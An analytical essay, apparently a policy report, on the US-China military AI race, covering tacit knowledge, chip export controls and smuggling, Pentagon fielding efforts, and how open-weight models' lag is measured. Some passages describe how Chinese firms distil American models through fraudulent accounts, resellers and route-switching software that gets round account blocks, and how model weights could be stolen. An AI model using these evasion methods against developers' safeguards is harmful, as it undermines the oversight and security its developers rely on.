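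Part of what engineers learn this way is *tacit knowledge*, skill that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files. Ashton Carter, a former defence secretary, and his co-authors drew the military lesson that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line Gilli and Gilli quote in War on the Rocks.

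The sociologists' own case was the atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that bomb-making depends on skills that reside in people. If one generation retired without training another, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later government would have to reinvent much of the craft. In The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

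The nuclear record also shows the limits of this argument, since the American monopoly was so short. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s exercise in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, which is a long way from building a working weapon, but the case suggests that the need for tacit knowledge delays a determined state more than it stops one.

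This scholarship is also in some tension with a policy of denial. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a reply to Gilli and Gilli, points out that governments impose export controls because technical barriers alone are not enough to prevent copying. If China could not copy American technology anyway, Washington would not need to forbid its sale.

### Engines and recipes

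Military AI has some parts that resemble a fighter engine and others that resemble a recipe, which anyone with a kitchen can follow.

| Part | Closer to | What governs copying |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Recipe | Papers describe them, and researchers take them to new employers |
| Trained weights | Recipe | They are a computer file, which takes minutes or hours to copy |
| Skill in training large models | In between | Staff learn by doing, but distillation offers a shortcut |
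| Advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Engine | Makers need rare equipment and decades of experience |
| Integration into complex weapons | Engine | Engineers need secret test data and years of trial and error |
| Integration into cheap drones | In between | The machines are simple, and a user can afford to lose many |

Model weights, unlike tacit knowledge, can be copied in full. Someone who steals them has the finished product and needs only chips to run it, whereas someone who steals bomb drawings still has to build the bomb. Companies keep their best weights secret for this reason. Distillation partly gets around this secrecy by capturing some of a model's abilities without the weights and without much of the skill that went into training it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that foreign firms can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way, according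 to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The copy may be worse than the original, but an army may not need the full capabilities.

Some software is hard to copy. Gilli and Gilli thought China could not copy aerospace software because it has to work with one particular aircraft's sensors, engines and weapons. A language model would need the same slow integration to fly a stealth fighter but hardly any to find flaws in computer networks, so cyber capabilities probably spread much faster than air combat ones. Cheap drones fall somewhere in between. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

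This division supports denying rivals chips but weakens the hope of keeping a lead in everything. It also makes chip controls harder to defend as military policy, because most of the world's AI chips serve civilians and an army may need only a small share. Even four percent of Nvidia's output is a great deal of computing power, and Beijing can give its armed forces priority. Tight controls may cripple Chinese companies that want millions of customers long before they affect a model for planning missile strikes. They would do more against military capabilities that require the largest training runs or huge numbers of copies of a model running at once.

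### Whether denial defeats itself

If China cannot buy American chips, it has a strong reason to build an industry that can replace them. In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, the consultancy American Global Strategies, though hawkish about Beijing, warns that broad controls push foreign firms towards other supply chains. It suspects that the controls on general-purpose AI are already no longer useful. It would keep only narrow controls at key chokepoints, and expects the United States to win by inventing faster and selling more widely. Rostoum thinks controls give American companies "a handful of years" and that China will eventually make advanced chips of its own.

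Anthropic replies that China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the export controls. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and a national chip investment fund years earlier, and its chipmakers are still far behind. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow that effort. If the executive is right, selling chips to China would not keep it dependent on American chips for long.

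This reply is only partly convincing, because the controls can still speed up a programme that existed before them. Many Chinese AI firms that would otherwise buy Nvidia's chips now have to buy Huawei's, and their orders pay for Huawei's next generation of chips.

A better reply is that the controls are meant to delay China. Dodge and Hochberg's estimate of five to ten years overlaps with Rostoum's of a handful, so the two sides disagree less about how long controls work than about what the time is worth. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and armed forces by 2028. If that is right, a five-year delay covers the period that matters most and is worthwhile even if it leads to a Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If AI instead changes war gradually over decades, as electricity changed industry, the United States will have used up its chokepoints early. China will no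 longer need American chips, so Washington will be unable to threaten to cut it off.

The value of delay also depends on what Washington does with it. Dodge and Hochberg would use the time to get further ahead, and their only plan for when the chokepoints fail is to have better AI. Anthropic would use some of it to talk to China about safety, and thinks such talks go best when the United States has a large lead. That puts it closer to Franck and colleagues, who also saw a head start as a source of bargaining strength. The Trump administration appears to be trying both approaches at once. It announced November's tighter chip rules as the president set off for talks with Xi Jinping, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

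## The case for fielding AI faster

A delay has no military value unless the country that gains it uses the time. Some American defence writers therefore focus on *fielding*, which means putting a technology into regular use by military units, including the training, purchasing and reorganisation this takes. They accept that the models will leak, but argue that if both sides soon have similar models, the advantage goes to whoever fields them first, and that a country can pursue this advantage without a treaty.

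### Ideas that nobody can hoard

Kyle Dotterrer, an army captain and research scientist at West Point, makes this argument most fully in a 2026 article for the academy's Modern War Institute. He starts from the premise that new algorithms cross borders within months or even weeks, which he calls "idea fluidity." The physics of the atomic bomb spread just as completely, but only nine countries have built one, because governments can withhold enriched uranium. Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, Dotterrer doubts that governments can withhold AI chips in the same way, since firms sell them all over the world.

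He thinks computing power at the front remains scarce. Ships, aircraft and forward bases may lose their connection to a distant data centre when an enemy jams it, so they have to run the model on whatever hardware and electricity they have with them. The armed forces are not well prepared for this. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI gives access to the company's models only through the cloud, which rules out building them into weapons or sensors.

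Engineers who can adapt a general model to a military problem are scarce too. Their skill is largely tacit, like that of the engine makers Gilli and Gilli described, so it spreads much more slowly than an algorithm. Dotterrer belonged to the first class of an army programme that trains officers in machine learning. He reports that its graduates do worse in promotion than the army as a whole, because the four-year programme takes up time they need for other career assignments. The army created a separate career track for AI officers in December 2025.

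Dotterrer thinks the remaining factor, the speed of the organisation itself, decides the contest. His argument is convincing on skills and organisation, but weaker as a reason to give up on chip controls, since computing power at the front line also needs chips. The models that run there are usually small, though, so controls on the most powerful chips would probably affect them least.

### Why inventors often lose the benefit

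The academic version of this argument predates today's AI models. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour rich, established powers, while those that disrupt careers and routines favour whoever can reorganise, often a newcomer. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to rebuild their way of fighting around it.

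By this theory, an established military should worry about AI. A commercial model costs little compared with a fleet of fighter jets, so most serious rivals will be able to afford one, and changing how staffs and units work will be harder. A Council on Foreign Relations blog post, *U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Is Still Possible* (2021), argued on similar grounds that no country could sustain a first-mover advantage in AI. It quoted the Pentagon's 2018 strategy, which said that success goes to the country that integrates a technology better. The United States has therefore professed this view for years but has had difficulty acting on it.

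Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, extends the argument to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift power towards the countries that spread them through many industries. Spreading them takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering more widely and overtook its rivals.

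Ding's argument only partly supports moving fast. If the benefits of AI arrive over decades, being first by a few months matters little, and a military might do better to train many units properly than to equip a few right away. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, similarly think the competition depends on how broadly armed forces integrate a capability, and they fear that use in the Pentagon will stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices.

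### The Pentagon's order to hurry

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to field AI faster, in a memo setting out the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). He told the Pentagon's chief AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. He also gave a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo lists testing and certification as "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing.

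Hegseth also launched seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarms, AI agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Each project's first demonstration was due within six months.

In the most disputed passage, Hegseth tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment normally means that an AI system does what its makers and users intend. The memo does not define the term, estimate either risk, or distinguish between a model that drafts travel forms and one that proposes targets. A mistake in targeting can kill the wrong people, whereas delaying the travel model adds almost no safety. The navy still repeated the trade-off in its own AI strategy later in the year, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

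In his memo, Hegseth asked for measures of each system's effect on the mission as well as the rate of adoption. Critics sometimes overstate how crude the memo is. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, for example, objects that it measures success by the rate of adoption. The more serious omission is that Hegseth asked for no measures of reliability.

### Results so far

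Office software has spread quickly. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). That is more than half of the three million people Hegseth wanted to reach. The Decoder's figure of 1.5 million *daily* users for June is hard to believe, because it would mean that nearly nine in ten users log on every day.

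New models have arrived more slowly. OpenAI announced on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that its chatbot would join the site. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that the launch was due early the next month. ChatGPT launched on 31 August, for unclassified work only, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. The 30-day target runs from a model's public release, so these dates do not directly measure performance against it, but a wait of almost seven months for a first version suggests that the target is ambitious.

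Anthropic's Claude never joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal because of a contract dispute. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, recounts that Anthropic wanted guarantees that its model would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use, the wording that Hegseth's memo had ordered for every AI contract. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and told staff to remove its products. In August a federal judge found this illegal. The dispute deprived the armed forces of access to a leading model, and a faster technical process would not have prevented that.

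Yet American forces had already used Claude in a war. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used it through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up military staff work, though a count of targets does not show how many were correct. The armed forces had been building Maven for years, so they could add a new model to a system that officers already knew.

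The pace-setting projects have shown less progress. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations and has said nothing about their status. The Pentagon's largest reorganisation has barely begun. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027, and that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress.

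### Weapons and drones

Weapons take far longer to deliver than software. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the costliest programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO expects that average to rise. Most of these programmes build ships, aircraft and missiles, so the figure is a poor guide to how long an AI planning tool would take. But it does apply to any AI that can't be used until a new aircraft is built.

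The Pentagon's fast-track route is meant to take five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Starting early did not help these programmes finish faster, and some ended without producing anything that units could use.

Small attack drones are a better test because they are cheap and can be mass-produced. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* described a plan to buy about 340,000 over two years for $1 billion, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each. Later testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee gave a lower target. Breaking Defense (2026) found that first-phase orders were a third short of the plan.

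Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, cites a statement by President Volodymyr Zelensky for the Ukrainian figure. That figure indicates a rough scale at best, because Zelensky has reason to advertise his country's industry and Ferguson discloses investments in AI.

| Measure | Drones | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plan, first phase | 30,000 | February to July 2026 | U.S. Army |
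| US orders, first phase | 20,000 | By June 2026 | Breaking Defense |
| US plan, whole programme | About 340,000 | Two years | U.S. Army |
| US aim in Senate testimony | Over 200,000 | By January 2028 | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Ukrainian output, expected | 10 million | 2026 | Zelensky, cited by Ferguson |

Ukraine would make the two-year American total in under two weeks at Zelensky's rate, and in 34 days at 10,000 a day, the lowest rate Ferguson gives. American deliveries have also lagged behind orders. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reported that only three manufacturers had completed theirs.

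The comparison is unfair in one way, because Ukraine is fighting for survival and uses up drones almost as fast as it makes them. An American stockpile of ten million would be out of date before it was used. The United States lacks the ability to expand production quickly and to change the design every few weeks, as Ukrainian firms do by working directly with front-line units. Working this way is the kind of organisational change Horowitz had in mind, and Ukraine made it under wartime pressure that a memo cannot reproduce.

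### China's supposed advantage

China tries to get civilian technology to its military through *military-civil fusion*, a policy that links private firms, universities and the armed forces. Dotterrer thinks it gives China institutions built for speed. Kahl and Mitre also call it a structural advantage in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The Cipher Brief claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow".

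The evidence for that last claim is thin. The Decoder describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, covering uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence and ship tracking. The requests show what Chinese officers want and are trying out, but not that units regularly use any of it. China also publishes nothing like GAO's record of delays.

China also has known weaknesses. It has not fought a war since 1979, so, as Ferguson points out, it has little combat data to train military AI on. Hegseth's memo lists two decades of such data among America's main advantages. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, weak networks and systems they could not trust. American officials make much the same complaints. Ding also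 finds China considerably better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through its economy. Fusion may get a product from a company to the army quickly, but officers still have to learn to use it.

### Haste and testing

Fielding AI faster is still a race, but to deploy the technology rather than invent it. Kahl and Mitre distinguish the race with China to integrate AI into the military from a "race to the bottom" in which both sides cut corners on safety. They want the United States to win the first and avoid the second, partly by sharing information with China about AI incidents. So a government can field AI quickly and still cooperate with its rival. It may need to cooperate, because better-equipped American units would do nothing to stop AI from spreading to terrorists.

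Fielding AI hastily can also defeat the purpose. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators may trust a fluent model too much and approve targets they should have questioned. If nobody has documented how the model fails, other operators will learn to distrust it and work around it, and the Pentagon will get little use from it.

Supporters of speed can reply that testing is slow partly because the Pentagon does it badly. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports GAO's advice to involve testers from the start, test in repeated rounds, and use "digital twins" (detailed simulations of real systems). The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes continuously measuring models' performance on standard tasks. Once such tests exist, staff can run them on each new model in days.

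This is a good reply for office tools and much planning software, but a weaker one for weapons, because an enemy will jam, deceive and improvise in ways that no standard test includes, and rare failures take many trials to find. Fast testing also needs testers, and *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts when GAO looked in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan remained unfinished.

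The White House has since asked for both speed and testing. Its June memorandum, NSPM-11, gives agencies 120 days to speed up their purchasing and to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also calls for a dedicated AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry say that the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but the text contains no such deadline.

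## How fast AI capabilities reach rivals

A new model gives the Pentagon an advantage over China only until China has a comparable one, and how long that takes depends on how the capability spreads. Ideas, finished models and chips reach China by different routes, so a measure that blocks one route may not affect the others.

### Ideas, and proof that they work

Research papers describe methods but rarely include the training data, the settings that worked or the many attempts that failed. Researchers who change employers take much of that knowledge with them. Companies can slow the spread of methods by publishing less, as OpenAI did with o1, but they can do less about what departing staff know. The contribution of staff movement is hard to estimate because there is no record of what engineers remember.

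Ideas also travel from China to the United States. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and that Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Closing off research would also deprive American companies of useful ideas.

DeepSeek's R1, its reply to OpenAI's o1, is the usual example of fast copying, and four months is the shortest estimate of how long the copying took. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind at its launch, counting from the day OpenAI released a preview of o1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used different tests for the research firm SemiAnalysis. On these, R1 began 12.1 points behind the best closed models, on a scale where 100 is the best result of the period. DeepSeek made up the difference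 with a revised R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview. The SemiAnalysis team also writes that nobody used the first R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration but is consistent with their scores.

DeepSeek probably didn't start from nothing when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Cloutier and colleagues write that by the middle of that year, every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to work out an answer. DeepSeek learned from o1's release which of several promising ideas to devote its chips to. A rival without such research would presumably have needed longer, so the case is poor evidence of how fast rivals can match capabilities that only one laboratory has been working on.

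### Open weights

When a company posts a model's weights, it passes on the finished product at once. The developer can then no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Only the hardware needed to run the model slows this route. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, so it needs a server full of advanced chips. But models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

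American open weights once gave Chinese developers much to build on, but they now offer much less because the best Chinese open model is ahead of the best American one. In early December 2026, Raschka scored Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Amazon's Ergo at 323, which put Ergo about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi. A ban on American open weights would therefore do little to slow China's leading laboratories unless an American company were about to release an open model better than Kimi.

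### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a company has to send it a great many questions and train its own model on the answers. If the answers include written reasoning, the company's model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the conclusions. The company still needs a capable model to start from.

Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach legitimately, so a company cannot catch such accounts by volume alone.

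In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six firms of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They described resellers called "transfer stations", which hide a user's location, and premium subscriptions that firms buy in bulk and share among developers. Some firms also use software that switches to another route when an American company blocks the first. Blocking accounts therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive but is unlikely to end it.

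How much the Chinese firms gain from distillation is disputed. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the firms' development strategy and say it greatly shortens the work. The agencies put the total distilled at billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Alibaba trained one of its 2024 models on 18 trillion tokens, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so even a hundred billion distilled tokens would have made up less than 1 percent of the training data. But a small amount of good material can make a large difference late in training, when the model already knows a great deal and developers are teaching it to reason and use tools.

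The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of whether Chinese progress depended on distillation. American companies had strengthened their defences, and for more than two months no Chinese laboratory released a model that attracted much notice. Some observers concluded that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. Moonshot then began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model beat GPT-6 Astra on one general index and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) took this as a direct counterexample to the view that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. Moonshot had already credited its previous model, K3, to its own inventions in model design.

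By Raschka's count, the lag at release shrank from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot may have trained the new model partly on answers it collected before the defences improved, or it may have kept collecting them afterwards. The result is evidence against the strongest claims for distillation, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot would have been just as close without it.

### Theft

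Unlike distillation, theft can give a rival a model that its owner has never released. Arbel and Tokson think American AI companies' security is often too weak to keep out hackers working for a capable state. They mention one breach in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company. They mention no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, though a successful theft might never become known.

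In the best-known prosecution over AI secrets, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing, for the benefit of China, thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers. Documents like these can save a rival some years of engineering, but only if it has the engineers and factories to use them, for the reasons Gilli and Gilli gave about stolen aircraft designs.

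A large model is slow to copy, which gives its owner some protection against theft. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold a one-terabyte model to ten megabytes a second, copying it takes about 28 hours, long enough that somebody may notice. A stolen model also keeps a rival level only until the victim trains a better one, when the rival has to break in again or fall behind.

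### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia then designed the H800, which complied with the rules because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on H800s. The department restricted the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia produced the weaker H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, but allowed them again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

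On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has several times the processing power of the H20, but is a generation older than the Blackwell chips, which remained banned. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, although H200s would soon be legal to sell with a licence.

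Washington has never kept the same export controls for long, so China's access to American chips has varied with policy as much as with evasion. Any assessment of the controls based on how far China lags needs to account for these changes.

Smugglers of AI chips usually deal in whole servers, which they order through a company that looks harmless. Megaspeed, a cloud firm in Singapore, is the largest suspected case. Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) summarises what reporters have found. A new Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed three weeks after the 2023 rules barred sales to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it went on to buy billions of dollars'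 worth of chips, backed by a commitment from Alibaba and outside financing.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suspects one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Suppliers could sell to Aivres without a licence because the rules don't forbid selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

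In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that the company's advanced chips were being smuggled into China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told the chairman (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

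Senators pressed him on how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he gave no figure. McGuire considers that number the most important thing the hearings were meant to establish. Without it, the testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but not whether smuggled chips make up a large or small part of China's computing power.

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent access to American chips, which was easier than smuggling them. They could train a model in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without moving any hardware. In November, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a remote-access rule meant to end this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a data centre needs a licence to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters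 or a parent in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned customers.

The rule took effect on 19 November, too late to affect any of the models whose lag analysts have measured so far, because developers had already trained them. It depends on data centres knowing who their customers really are, which Nvidia's own checks appear to have failed to establish. McGuire expects Congress to pass further controls by the end of the year. One bill would block Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, and another would ban exports of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which use older technology than its extreme ultraviolet machines.

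### How to measure a lag

To find how far behind a follower is, one takes its best score today and looks for the first day on which the leader had that score. The lag is the time since then:

lag = today − first day the leader reached the follower's present score.

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any open-weight model on the general index Raschka used. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. This lag had been 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot posted Kimi's weights. It grew because it is measured to the current date, so it increases by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then drops suddenly.

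The calculation measures how old the follower's capability is, so it cannot predict how long the leader's newest advance will last. By December Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368 against Kimi's 337, and nobody knows when an open model will reach 368. AISI gives a similar warning about cyber operations. In July it found that open models had caught up with closed models from the previous winter, but its results could not predict how soon they would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

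| Source | Date (2026) | What the tests cover | How the source finds the match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, from many benchmarks | Most recent leader not significantly better than the best open model, averaged over each day since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks on networks | Release dates of open and closed models with similar results | 4 to 7 months |
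| Epoch AI | October | Cyber ability | When closed models stood at the score of GLM-5.3, the best open model | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability, from many benchmarks | First closed model with at least the same score | 93 days |

Other estimates fall in or near this range. Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind on 291 tasks in offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In September, Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, which tests spatial understanding rather than the usual programming or mathematics. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a much wider range, saying open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

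### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This lenient test gave a lag of four months. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the same data gave a lag of six months.

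The choice of test makes an even larger difference. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, made before Kimi K3 appeared, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are kept secret. The likely explanation is that public questions leak into training data and developers can train models on close imitations of them. If followers do this more than leaders, public tests understate the gap. Private tests can exaggerate it. Organisers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some "private" questions had also been exposed to closed-model developers, which would inflate their models' scores.

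Experience with real work is consistent with the private tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools for using the model and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks. Armed forces have the same reason to discount the scores, since their tasks resemble neither public benchmarks nor the work of a software company.

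Even narrow tests can give different estimates of the lag. On AISI's short cyber tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

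The scores also don't account for price. Each attempt on that network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A user with a fixed budget could make nearly two attempts with GLM-5.2 for every one with a closed model, which partly makes up for its lag in capability.

Unreleased models bias every estimate in the table, because each lag is measured from a model's public release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If the American government can use a model during such a delay, its lead over public Chinese models is longer than the table shows by the length of the delay. Chinese laboratories also hold models back, though perhaps for less time, and no dataset includes whatever the Chinese army has built in secret.

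The open-weight lag can also overstate China's lag, because Chinese companies may sell access to a model before they release its weights. Willison reported at the time that Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it posted the weights. China was therefore 52 days behind when access went on sale, and the rest of the world was 64 days behind when the weights came out. The difference would be larger if a Chinese company kept its best model closed for good. Alibaba keeps some models closed, but in Epoch AI's data from May its closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below the 151.6 of the open Kimi K2.6. Open-weight models were therefore a fair proxy for public Chinese ability in 2026, though they would stop being one if Beijing told its companies to stop releasing them.

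It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues think that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation, but they have data on only three generations. Catching up took eight and a half months in the previous generation and either 4.8 or six months in the latest, depending on which American model one starts from. They also measure the time taken to match the first model of each generation, which is no longer the leader by then. Epoch AI found that the average lag rose slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks was between six and ten months in 2025 and has since fallen. These changes are only a few months, and the measures differ from one another by about as much.

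None of the estimates measures how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries had equally good models but one ran ten times as many copies, a benchmark would show no lag between them. Chip controls are most likely to produce this kind of difference, so a short lag in benchmark scores is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

### From a civilian model to a military one

After a Chinese company matches an American model, the Chinese army still has to field the company's model before benefiting from it. Researchers and arms makers in China have publicly described several attempts to do this.

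The earliest well-known example is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, which Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science. They built ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, with 13 billion parameters. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce this once the weights were public. The researchers trained ChatBIT further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for this purpose, and did not say whether any unit had used it. Llama's small models were well behind the best models by then, so the paper is better evidence of interest in such tools than of their capability.

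DeepSeek's models reached the arms industry faster. The company released R1 in January 2025, and the following month the state arms maker Norinco presented a military support vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. A language model can be connected to an existing vehicle in a few weeks, but that is far too little time to test the combination properly. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University later reported that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. This comparison measures only speed, not the quality of the assessments, and planners would not normally work through 10,000 scenarios, since most would be useless.

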